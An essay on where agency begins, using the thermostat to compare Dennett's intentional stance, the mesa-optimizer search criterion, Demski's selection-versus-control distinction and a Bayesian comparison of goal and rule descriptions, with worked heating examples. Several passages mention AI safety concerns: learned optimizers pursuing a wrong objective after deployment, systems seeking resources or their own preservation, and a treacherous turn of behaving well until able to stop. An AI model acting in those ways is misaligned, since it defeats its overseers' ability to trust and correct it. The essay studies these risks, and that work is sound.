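# Criteria that exclude the thermostat from agency: search, learning and policy adaptation

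## Thermostats and the question of where agency begins

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and switches a heater on and off to keep the room near a chosen temperature. Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence researchers use it as a borderline case for theories of agency. In the loosest sense, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a mouse looking for food, or perhaps a program that plays chess. The thermostat fits this description well. It responds to what it measures, and it brings rooms that start at very different temperatures to about the same warmth. People readily describe it as trying to keep the room comfortable, but few of them think it is an agent in the sense that a mouse is.

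Several definitions of agency therefore include a condition that a thermostat does not meet. The condition varies between definitions, and some writers hold that no such condition exists.

### A room at 20 degrees

Suppose that time runs in steps. At the start of each step the thermostat reads the temperature and sets the heater for that step. With the heater on, the room gains 1.0 degree; with the heater off, it loses 0.5. The *setpoint*, which is the value a controller holds its measured quantity near, is 20 degrees. The thermostat's whole rule is "on if below 20". Here is the room starting from 18 degrees:

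| Step | Temperature at the start | Heater | Temperature at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | on | 19.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | on | 20.0 |
| 3 | 20.0 | off | 19.5 |
| 4 | 19.5 | on | 20.5 |
| 5 | 20.5 | off | 20.0 |
| 6 | 20.0 | off | 19.5 |

After step 6 the room is back at 19.5 degrees, where step 4 began, and the same three steps repeat as long as nothing else changes. The heater then runs one step in three, and the temperature averages exactly 20. Other starting temperatures give slightly different cycles, but they all end up in a band from 19.5 to just under 21 degrees, since the heater runs exactly when the temperature is below 20.

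A thermostat works by *feedback*. The heater changes the temperature, which then determines what the heater does next. The online essay *Feedback is central to agency* contrasts this with feed-forward control, in which a designer works out the right outputs beforehand and the device produces them. Its example is a car with every turn programmed in, which can drive one precisely known route but is no use among other vehicles whose positions nobody knew in advance.

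A timer would be the thermostat's feed-forward counterpart. If it runs the heater on, on, off once and then repeats on, off, off, it reproduces the table exactly, and nobody watching the heater on the run from 18 degrees could tell the two devices apart. If the room starts at 15 degrees instead, the thermostat heats for five steps and reaches 20. The timer takes the room through 16, 17, 16.5, 17.5, 17 and 16.5 degrees, and the room remains permanently three degrees too cold.

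A *fixed feedback controller* measures a quantity and corrects it by a rule that never changes. A simple thermostat is one, since it always switches its heater on and off by the same rule. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own rule while they run, raise separate problems.

### Policies, and policies that have stopped changing

Researchers in machine learning call such a rule a *policy*: whatever maps the things a system has observed to the things it does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, define a policy as a probability distribution over a system's next action, given the whole history of its observations and actions up to that point. The thermostat's policy is about as small as a useful one can be. Of the whole history only the latest reading matters, and one of the two actions always has probability 1. Writing π for the policy and T for the temperature:

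π(T) = on, if T < 20
π(T) = off, if T ≥ 20

The word "adaptive" tends to blur the difference between an action and a policy. *Feedback is central to agency* counts thermostats among adaptive systems because their behaviour depends on what their sensors detect. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, maintain that an existing thermostat will not adapt if somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room. These claims are compatible because the first is about the action of switching the heater, which varies with the temperature, while the second is about the policy, which stays "on if below 20" whatever the heater does to the room.

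Most policies of interest to AI researchers are trained rather than designed by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and its parameters are adjusted so that it earns more reward in future. Training usually stops at some point. A *frozen policy* is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. It can still respond to new observations, as the thermostat does, but its mapping from observation to action is fixed.

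A frozen policy can be complex. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. This network plays Go at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. Its mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while the thermostat's fits on one line. But both are unchanging maps from input to output, which is a large part of why thermostats come up in arguments about advanced AI. Anyone who says the thermostat is not an agent because its rule never changes has to consider whether the Go network is one.

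### Dennett on the thermostat

Much of the thermostat's fame in these debates comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. *True Believers* (1981) develops the idea more fully and describes the *intentional stance* as a strategy for prediction. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever furthers those desires in the light of those beliefs.

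Dennett compares the intentional stance with two other strategies. The physical stance predicts a thing's behaviour from what it is made of and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that the thing works as designed, which is how almost anybody can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance is useful when both of these are impractical, as they nearly always are with people. Dennett thinks it also works, more or less, on mammals, fish, insects, clams and chess computers. He says it works on the thermostat too, which will switch off the boiler as soon as it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough.

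We can test this on the table above by ascribing to the thermostat a desire for the room to be as close to 20 degrees as possible at the end of the step, along with true beliefs about the present temperature and what the heater does. At 19.0 degrees, heating brings the room to 20 and waiting brings it to 18.5, so a rational agent with that desire heats. At 20.0 degrees, heating overshoots by one degree and waiting undershoots by half a degree, so the agent waits. The stance predicts all six rows correctly, and so does the rule.

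Dennett recognises that success of this kind is easy to achieve. His example is the lectern he was speaking from. If we suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. If this made the lectern an intentional system (his term for anything whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably), everything would be one. Dennett replies that the stance adds no predictive power here, because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit.

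The thermostat is a slightly better candidate for an intentional system than the lectern, but *True Believers* still calls it "as degenerate a case of intentional system as could conceivably hold our attention". Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to grant it about half a dozen beliefs (that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on, and so on) and fewer desires. He then takes most of this back, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other sensors and switches, so its states concern a particular boiler only because somebody attached it to that boiler. Strictly, then, it can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will help.

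According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett's later chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) gives a neater formulation: the thermostat is the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They add their own reason for treating it as a borderline case, which is that describing its rule is about as simple as describing its goal. The rule is to heat whenever the reading falls below the set value, and the goal is to keep the room near that value. By contrast, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics predicts directly.

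Dennett rules out the lectern because the intentional stance gives observers no predictive power they lacked before. But he also concedes that engineers can fully understand a thermostat without any talk of belief, and that for other people such talk is a convenient and mostly harmless aid. So for the engineer, the thermostat looks rather like the lectern. Dennett does not accept that a thing could be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He argues that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. He may well be right, but the thermostat's place on the list is still much less secure than the chess computer's, because the stance is often the only practical way to predict what a chess computer will do.

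In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues that an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and that no single chemical explanation covers all those cases and only those. The description "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does cover them, so it captures a unity that a physiological account would miss. A thermostat is different because one sensor works one switch, and a single mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

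Dennett distinguishes thermostats from people by imagining a thermostat that gradually gains abilities. It gets a second way to learn about the temperature, through an eye that can detect shivering occupants and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It gets enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to transplant. The plain thermostat could control a water tank just as well, but the enriched one would detect the change of surroundings and enter a different internal state. Eventually its states have practically only one sensible interpretation, and Dennett is then willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room. He finds "no magic moment" in this progression,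 only differences of degree, but they are so great that understanding a simple system helps very little in understanding how a complicated one, such as a human being, is organised.

### Why anyone wants a line

If the differences are all of degree, it may seem pedantic to ask where agency begins. Two practical concerns have kept researchers asking.

The developers of a frozen policy specified the training and not the policy itself, so they may not know whether it pursues goals of its own. Kenton and colleagues give two reasons why the answer matters for safety. Goal-directed behaviour can become harmful in conditions the designers did not anticipate, and systems with quite different goals may all come to seek resources or their own preservation, because these help with almost any goal. Thermostats and float valves raise neither concern, so a definition of agency that includes them does not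 by itself identify the systems that call for caution.

A comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay that introduces Dennett's account to people working on AI safety, objects to defining an agent only as a system that the intentional stance predicts well. Arguments for catastrophic risk from AI predict that a system will behave in some new and dangerous way once it is deployed, and people explain this by saying that it will be an agent with the wrong goal. The commenter argues that, under this definition, calling the system an agent explains very little, because we still need to know why the stance predicts it well. On this view, "agent" has to refer to something that explains behaviour in new conditions, rather than just provide a convenient summary of past behaviour.

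The other concern is about causal models, which consist of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and an equation that gives each variable's value from its causes. For the room, the variables might be the temperature now, the heater, and the temperature one step later. In a causal *game*, the modeller marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Each decision variable has a policy instead of an equation, and a decision-maker chooses the policy that maximises expected utility.

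The heater's state can be modelled as an ordinary variable or as a decision. The two diagrams look much the same, but they make different predictions if, for example, somebody alters the heater so that it cools. If the state is a decision, and the decision-maker knows of the alteration before choosing, the model predicts a new policy of turning the heater off when the room is below 20 degrees. If the state is an ordinary variable, the old equation still holds, and a room at 18 degrees gets colder and colder. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume one diagram or the other without much justification, and that a mistake at this stage carries through into any safety analysis built on it. They want a test that tells the modeller which variables to mark.

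### Where the line might go

The proposals differ in the evidence they use to decide whether a system is an agent. Some depend on what happens inside the system, specifically whether it compares possible plans before acting. A self-driving car does this when it simulates the next few seconds of traffic, but a thermostat does not. Others count a system as an agent to the extent that a goal predicts its observed behaviour better than a direct statement of its input-output rule does. A third group depends on how the system would behave under changed conditions, above all whether its policy would change if its actions began to have different effects.

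Another view, opposed to all of these, is that there is no line to draw. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* adopts this view from Dennett and advises AI researchers to stop debating whether future systems will "be agents" and instead debate how much sense it makes to treat a particular system as one, based on the information available.

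## The view that an agent searches over options inside itself

On one view of agency, an agent must compare options internally before it acts, which a thermostat doesn't do. At 19.0 degrees the thermostat turns the heater on without computing what would happen if the heater stayed off. A chess program does compare options, because it goes through many possible moves and scores the positions they lead to before it plays one. The definition usually behind this view comes from a paper on machine learning.

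### What makes a system an optimizer

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) study what happens when training produces a model that is itself an *optimizer*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function that it explicitly represents. An objective function gives each possibility a score; one for heating plans might deduct points for every degree the room is above or below 20°C.

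The search space can consist of outputs, plans, policies, strategies or anything similar, so the criterion includes planning algorithms, which search through plans, and learning algorithms, which search through possible settings of a network's parameters. It excludes lookup tables. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that learns the correct output for each input separately will never be an optimizer. The thermostat is excluded for the same reason, since it is in effect a lookup table with two rows.

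The system also has to look for possibilities that score high, though it doesn't have to find the best one or examine them all. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, qualifies even though it only makes a long series of small improvements. A program that listed a thousand plans and picked one at random would not qualify.

Of the definition's requirements, the thermostat comes closest to meeting the explicit objective, because it stores its target temperature, 20 degrees. But it compares that target only with the room's current temperature. To score its options, it would have to compare the target with the temperatures that heating and waiting would each produce, and it never computes those.

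Finally, the search has to be internal. Whether something is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it physically runs, not on its inputs and outputs, so one device can be an optimizer while another that always behaves the same way is not. A trained network that searches internally is a *mesa-optimizer*, a word the paper coins as the counterpart of "meta-optimizer". The learning algorithm that produced the network is the *base optimizer*.

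This definition covers optimizers, not agents. Gradient descent satisfies it, but hardly anybody thinks gradient descent is an agent. Using the definition to exclude thermostats from agency is therefore a further step that needs its own defence. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher whose work influenced the paper, takes a step of this kind. He describes his outlook as the view "that agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system".

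### The bottle cap

The paper uses a bottle cap as its example of something that is not an optimizer. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. The example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018), which credits it to the researcher Abram Demski.

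Filan worried that people would write programs containing optimizers without noticing. For example, a network trained to choose actions that earn a high reward might itself search for actions that score well on a different measure, one that correlated with the reward before deployment but may not afterwards. He wanted a definition that a programmer could check against the source code before running anything. He therefore rejected definitions close to Dennett's, which apply only to systems that nobody can usefully predict mechanically. Anyone with the source code can compute the program's behaviour mechanically, so such a definition fails in the case he cares about.

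He then considers a comparative definition, under which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective is met much better than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. The thermostat passes easily. Without it, the heater stays off and the room loses half a degree per step. If a coin toss replaces it, the room warms by an average of a quarter of a degree per step, without limit. But the bottle cap passes too, since the water would evaporate or spill without it.

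Filan is uneasy about excluding the cap on the grounds that it is easier to describe as a rigid object of a certain shape than as an optimizer. He thinks a system that optimizes badly in complicated but predictable ways should surely still count. So he adds a case that is hard to describe in any terms, his liver. If it were missing or behaved very differently, he would earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him much richer. It still seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

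He later noticed, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, that the comparative definition can also go wrong in the other direction, by excluding some optimizers. For example, the room might have a controller that searches through heating plans and a backup that takes over as soon as somebody removes the controller. The room would be just as comfortable without the first controller, so by the comparative test that controller optimizes nothing, however much it searches.

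Filan offered no replacement definition, but he was convinced that a good one would refer to the internal details of the algorithm. Reviewing the post later, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed a definition that lets people determine from a controller's mechanism whether it is an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that this makes it hard to tell whether a given trained model is one. So far, the search criterion works best on programs whose developers coded the search by hand.

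### Why search, if coherent goals are the worry

Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, the *behavioural objective*, for what a system appears from outside to be pursuing. More formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from a system's actions what reward it would be maximising. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, including bricks. The bottle cap's may be no more than "1 if the cap does what it in fact does, 0 otherwise", which is not useful. The paper suggests that real optimizers are more likely to have a meaningful one, because they systematically select their outputs for it.

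The thermostat fits this pattern badly. It does not search, but "keep the room near 20 degrees" is a short, informative and correct description of what it will do from any starting temperature. Its behavioural objective is not empty like the bottle cap's, so any objection to calling the thermostat an agent needs a different basis.

The paper's ultimate worry is a system that pushes the world towards a coherent but unsafe objective. In a footnote, the paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent, but adds that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. I think this is a serious concession, because if search is unnecessary, some systems that don't search are as worrying as those that do.

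There are still practical reasons to focus on search. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained that he wants to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Training has biases that act on the inside of the network, such as a bias towards simplicity. To know whether these biases favour optimizers, researchers need some idea of what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is. If "optimizer" only means "something that people can describe well as an optimizer", researchers have a much harder time knowing where to begin.

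Hubinger and colleagues also give a small model of when training would favour search. Suppose that an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The base optimizer has a total effort of P to spend. It can spend f(x) of this on building a model that does an amount x of searching for itself whenever it runs, and it spreads the rest evenly over the situations. The effort that goes into each situation is then:

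(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With 5 situations, the total for each is 200 − x, so it is best to build in no search. With 100 situations, the total for each is 10 + 0.9x, so it is best to build in as much as possible. The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but the idea behind it is plausible. Simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, while the best programs for chess and Go in 2019 all searched. A thermostat doesn't need search either, since one short rule covers every temperature. Search also matters for a reason unrelated to thermostats. A system that searches can find a good action in a situation its training never covered, and if its objective is wrong, it can pursue that objective there just as competently.

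### A controller that searches

It is easy to build a searching controller for the room from the previous tables. Its program contains a model of the room, in which heating adds 1.0 degree and waiting subtracts 0.5. It lists all eight ways to set the heater over the next three steps and predicts the temperature at the end of each step. For each schedule it squares the three distances from 20 degrees and adds them up, and then it picks the schedule with the lowest total. From 18 degrees the results are:

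| Schedule | Predicted temperatures | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 19.0, 20.0, 21.0 | 2.00 |
| **on, on, off** | **19.0, 20.0, 19.5** | **1.25** |
| on, off, on | 19.0, 18.5, 19.5 | 3.50 |
| on, off, off | 19.0, 18.5, 18.0 | 7.25 |
| off, on, on | 17.5, 18.5, 19.5 | 8.75 |
| off, on, off | 17.5, 18.5, 18.0 | 12.50 |
| off, off, on | 17.5, 17.0, 18.0 | 19.25 |
| off, off, off | 17.5, 17.0, 16.5 | 27.50 |

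This device contains a search space, an evaluation and an explicit objective, so it is an optimizer by the definition. Yet it switches on and off exactly as the thermostat does.

The search picks the same three settings as the thermostat's rule from every half degree between 18 and 20.5, but the two differ at 19.9. There the thermostat heats, because 19.9 is below 20, and the room goes to 20.9 and then drifts down through 20.4 to 19.9, for a total of 0.98. The search picks off, on, off, which takes the room through 19.4, 20.4 and 19.9, for a total of 0.53. The searching controller waits because it predicts how far one step of heating would overshoot, which the thermostat's rule doesn't take into account.

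### Selection and control

Demski supplied the bottle cap example, but he was not satisfied with the definition it came to illustrate. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, he argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two rather different sorts of process.

An ordinary optimization algorithm performs *selection*. It constructs a candidate, such as one combination of weights for a neural network, gets feedback on how good it is, and tries another. It can return to any option at any time, looking at one option does not change how good the others are, and only the final output matters. A heat-seeking missile performs *control*, using sensors and steering to fly a single path. Each decision counts and affects which decisions are available later. To judge how well the missile has done, an observer has to compare its flight with flights that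 never took place, and may also have to guess what it was aiming for.

The searching controller does both. It can test the schedule "off, off, off" in its model of the room and discard it without affecting the room. In the room itself, it gets only one sequence of temperatures and cannot go back to try another. Demski compares this to the difference between a map and a territory. The search finds options that are good according to the model, but success as a controller depends on the actual room, so a thorough search can still pick a bad schedule if the model is bad.

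He reads the mesa-optimizer definition as covering selection and explicitly ruling out control. His own examples, which he arranges in a series, show that the only controllers it rules out are those with no selection inside them.

Bottle caps come first because they have no meaningful sensors or actuators and do one job very predictably. Thermostats come next because they work by feedback. Real thermostats store their target temperature, but Demski points out that a similar device with many sensors and many kinds of correction might not represent its target in any one place.

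Plants, the next in the series, are like that. He describes them as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated environments, with no apparent target stored anywhere. A guided missile may go further and use a simple model of the world to track its target. If it steers by explicit formulae, as he supposes (he isn't sure about real missiles), it represents an objective and reasons about how to reach it, but it has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense because it never searches. The series ends with chess programs. Playing a game is a control problem, since every move counts, but the program solves it by searching through moves. Demski thinks such a controller is clearly agent-like. He also thinks things become agent-like somewhere before this stage, though he does not say where.

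Demski and the paper disagree mainly about plants and missiles, not the thermostat, which Demski places just above the bottle cap without claiming that it is an agent. He finds plants "relatively agentic", while Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example of organisms that are not trying to achieve anything and merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected in advance. A threshold at internal search excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes everything else in Demski's ranking up to and including the missile, which is far more than necessary if the aim was only to exclude the thermostat.

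The difference also matters for safety. Demski notes that a controller without search could still optimize powerfully for the wrong thing, though not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is in a position to stop doing so. He would prefer that people study the different distinctions separately, along with the dangers of each, but he does not say that the paper drew the wrong line.

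He has trouble making his own distinction exact. Quality of feedback doesn't separate selection from control, because a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature is still a controller. He gets further by asking whether only the end result counts or each outcome counts along the way. But evolution seems to him obviously a case of selection, and it looks more like a process where each outcome counts. He ends by suggesting that selection and control may be two types of analysis instead of two types of object, in which case people could apply both to the same thermostat, and he says that he is probably still somewhat confused.

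### How much search is enough?

Anyone can describe the thermostat as picking the better of two actions, which is how the original six rows were predicted using Dennett's intentional stance. If such a description were enough to count as search, the thermostat would be an optimizer with a search space of two actions.

One reply is that the description includes something the thermostat doesn't do. When the room is at 19.0 degrees, nothing in the thermostat corresponds to 18.5, the temperature that would result from waiting. The searching controller stores this number in memory, where an engineer could find it. The requirement of internal search is meant to distinguish these two cases, and it does so here.

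But suppose somebody actually builds the two-option device. It predicts the temperature after heating and the temperature after waiting, and picks whichever is closer to 20. Its search is internal, its objective is explicit, and it satisfies every part of the definition. Yet T + 1 is closer to 20 than T − 0.5 exactly when T is below 19.75, so the device behaves just like a thermostat with the rule "on if below 19.75". The controller with eight schedules looks further ahead, but if it repeats its search at each step and carries out only the first setting, it also heats exactly when the room is below 19.75. It is strange to make agency depend on a few additions and a comparison.

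Someone who only wants to define optimizers can accept this result and count the two-option device as a very small, harmless one. A threshold for agency requires a stricter criterion, perhaps a minimum amount of search. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power by how many times a search halves the space of possibilities. Choosing one of two settings is one halving, or one bit, and choosing one of eight schedules is three. A controller that planned twenty steps ahead would choose among 1,048,576 schedules, which is twenty bits. This scale doesn't show where agency begins. Anyone setting a minimum would also have to account for the fact that in this room a bigger search does no better than a one-line rule.

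Another possibility is to count only searches that no short rule could replace. This would exclude every controller for our room and include a good chess program, which is roughly what people want. But it changes the criterion. The chess program and the two-option device both search, so the test would separate them by how long a rule would have to be to replace the search.

### The route planner

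A navigation program raises the opposite difficulty. It searches possible routes for the quickest, scoring each by an explicit estimate of travel time, so it is clearly an optimizer. But most people would not call it an agent. If they are right, internal search is not sufficient for agency.

This also leaves the definition of an optimizer intact, because the definition doesn't imply that optimizers are agents. To defend search as part of an account of agency, one can add a condition about what the search is for. A tentative online post, *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization*, distinguishes optimizing for a goal, where a system acts on its surroundings to achieve that goal, from running a search as part of some task. The navigation program seems only to run a search as part of a task. If the driver ignores its directions, it computes a new route but does nothing to make the driver follow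 it. The post's author is unsure whether the distinction is real or non-trivial, and it seems less clear when the same program steers a self-driving car.

The added condition is roughly Demski's notion of control, so the combined requirement is for a control process with selection inside it. This correctly excludes the navigation program, which searches but does not act, and the thermostat, which acts but does not search. It correctly includes a chess program playing a real game, which does both. But it also includes the two-option device, which searches through its options and then switches the heater, so the requirement still has to specify how much search is enough.

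## The view that an agent is what goals predict better than rules do

The search criterion classifies two controllers differently even though they switch the same heater at the same moments, and it excludes AlphaGo's policy network however well the network plays. Both results seem odd if agency should show in what a system does. Orseau and colleagues ask which of two kinds of description better predicts a system's behaviour, regardless of what is inside it. A device description specifies the output for each input directly. An agent description specifies a goal, and its predictions rest on the assumption that the system acts to achieve that goal. Both descriptions can fit the same object, so the answer is a probability.

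### From a record of behaviour to a probability

The observer has a record of inputs and outputs, such as temperature readings and heater settings. Many devices could have produced it, so the observer considers a whole set of them, gives each device d a prior weight w(d), and adds up the weighted probabilities that they assign to the recorded outputs. The total is the *device mixture*:

M_d = Σ w(d) × P(outputs | inputs, d)

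The *agent mixture* takes more work. For each candidate goal, the observer first calculates the best action in every situation, given how the environment works. Real agents make mistakes, so the model assumes that the system picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows ε in advance, so the observer averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are two possible actions, exactly one of them is best at each of T steps, and the system takes it T⁺ times, the average is:

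1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, T⁺)]

Here C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. Twenty correct actions out of 20 give 1/21, while a single mistake gives 1/420. The weighted sum over all the goals is the agent mixture, M_g. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, but it outputs a probability for the whole record instead of a single most likely goal.

Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability, so Bayes' rule reduces to:

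P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

There is no third option. Anything that goals predict badly counts as a device, even if rules predict it badly too.

The result now depends on which devices and goals the observer considers. In the most general version, the observer considers every computable device and weights each by 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its shortest description. The paper points out a difficulty with this version. The set of devices includes programs that calculate the best actions for a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of one such program. A prior that also penalises long computations would weaken this effect, but it would not penalise agent descriptions for the computation that planning takes, so everything may look like an agent. As a possible correction, the paper suggests doubling the penalty on the length of a goal.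 It gives no independent reason for doubling the penalty rather than, say, tripling it, although the size of the correction affects which systems count as agents.

### The triangle and the balloons

The experiments use a much smaller set of hypotheses. A triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). The agent mixture contains four goals, one for reaching each balloon. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons) and to its own last move. That makes 24 contexts with four possible moves in each, and so 4^24 (about 280 trillion) deterministic devices. The device mixture also allows for errors, with a separate set of move probabilities for each context.

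The paper reports negative log likelihoods, which are minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gives to the recorded moves. Lower is better, and a mixture whose value is lower by 1 gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Probability of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | under 0.001 |
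| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | over 0.999 |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | under 0.001 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

(For the wall-following run, the paper also prints a logarithm of the agent's probability that doesn't match these two likelihoods, but agency is extremely improbable on either figure.)

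The blue balloon is hard to reach, so reaching it is good evidence of a goal despite the detours. Neither mixture predicts the random run well. Assigning probability 1/4 to each move would score 138.6, slightly better than both.

In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then switches to another. The device mixture scores 64.49, and agents that keep a single goal do much worse, at 92.14. Orseau and colleagues then allow the goal to change during the run, with a probability that falls over time. The agents' score drops to 30.30, and the triangle now counts as almost certainly an agent. Its moves are the same in both calculations, and only the observer's assumptions about agents have changed.

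This experiment does exclude one fixed reactive rule, wall-following. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that people may be tempted to say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but they think it stops looking like an agent once somebody states the rule. However, avoiding walls is not one of the four goals, so the agent mixture could never have scored well on this run.

Suppose an observer of the circling run adds a fifth goal, to run round exactly that circuit, so that each of the 25 moves is the only best one. With equal weights, this goal alone lowers the agent score to the logarithm of 5 × 26, or 4.87, far below the device's 18.01. The goal is contrived and could fairly be given a much lower weight, but that weight would have to fall to about 1 in 2.5 million before the two explanations tied. The problem is general, because *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo,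 2025) proves that every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment.

### The thermostat's probability of agency

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, so they don't exclude it. They didn't run their experiment on a thermostat, but the following calculation uses their formulas to show what the knife edge means. It is only an illustration.

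An observer sees a thermostat 10 times when the room is clearly cold and 10 times when it is clearly warm. It heats every time in the cold and never in the warmth. For the device mixture, the two readings are two contexts, each with its own unknown probability of heating. If p is the probability of the correct setting in one context, ten correct settings have probability p^10. The average of p^10 over all values of p is 1/11, and the two contexts together give:

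M_d = 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121

For the agent mixture, suppose that the observer considers K goals with equal weights. The goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees fits all 20 settings and contributes 1/21. The exact opposite goal, keeping the room away from 20 degrees, fits just as well if the agent gets every single action wrong. That is an error rate of 1, which the average over ε includes, so this goal contributes another 1/21. (The oddity is harmless. If the observer only allows error rates below one half, the opposite goal drops out, but the right one counts double.) If the other goals fit badly, then:

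M_g ≈ (2/K) × (1/21)

The probability of agency is therefore about 242 / (242 + 21K). The first row of the next table gives the results, and the other rows give results for longer records.

| Observations in each context | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

More goals make agency less probable because each goal starts with a smaller share of the weight. Longer observation makes agency more probable, even though the thermostat does nothing new. With N observations in each context, the device mixture is 1/(N + 1)², while the agent mixture is proportional to 1/(2N + 1). The device mixture falls faster because it has two unknown probabilities, one for cold and one for warmth, while the agent mixture has only one error rate. The odds in favour of agency therefore grow roughly as N/K, so an observer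 who watches long enough becomes almost certain that the thermostat is an agent.

This growth depends on how the observer describes devices, and a different description removes it. A device that reads only "cold" or "warm" can follow just four deterministic rules: the thermostat's, its reverse, always on and always off. If the observer gives these rules equal weights and a single error rate, as with the goals, the device mixture becomes (2/4) × (1/21). There are also four natural goals for the room: near 20 degrees, away from 20, as hot as possible and as cold as possible. These goals lead to the same four sets of predictions as the rules, so with K = 4 the two mixtures are identical, and the probability of agency is exactly one half however long the observer watches.

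A finer sensor, by contrast, raises the probability of agency. If the observer returns to the original device mixture but distinguishes ten temperatures and sees each one twice, two correct settings in a context contribute 1/3, so the probability that the mixture assigns to the observations falls to 1/59,049. Even with 100 goals, the probability of agency is at least 0.98. With 20 observations and 100 goals, the same thermostat therefore gets either 0.10 or at least 0.98, depending on how the observer divides up the temperature readings.

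This would probably not trouble Orseau and colleagues, who call their definition relative and say that the probability includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. But anyone who hoped the comparison would exclude thermostats needs a reason, other than getting that answer, to prefer one set of hypotheses over another.

### Too few behaviours, and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues take this approach to mean that a system is an agent if an objective compresses the description of its behaviour. Their first objection is that this criterion fails in simple settings. A system that sets one binary variable has so few possible policies that each already has a very short description, which a goal cannot shorten.

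The version with four rules and four goals supports them. A defender could reply that "undecided" is the correct answer for a thermostat, since nothing about such a small system favours either description. That reply is less convincing for a mouse that turns left or right towards cheese. If the observer records only the smell and the turn, the mouse has the same four policies as the thermostat and gets the same probability of one half. The defender can say that the observer should record more of what the mouse does, and in practice that seems right. But then the method cannot settle whether a single variable in a causal model is a decision, which is what Kenton and colleagues want to know.

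Their second objection is that the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may count accidentally optimal systems as agents. Their example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but nobody thinks it is trying to reduce the flow.

The rock is a weak counterexample to the original formulas. It has one context and always does the same thing, so both mixtures average over a single unknown probability. The agent mixture can never exceed the device mixture, and the probability of agency is at most one half. A better counterexample is a lookup table that somebody filled in at random and that happens to contain the right action for each of 20 situations. The method would classify that table as an agent. But with two possible actions, the chance of such a table is less than one in a million, so an observer who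 finds one should usually suspect a designer or some process of selection. The objection about accidents doesn't apply directly to a thermostat, because somebody designed it to be optimal.

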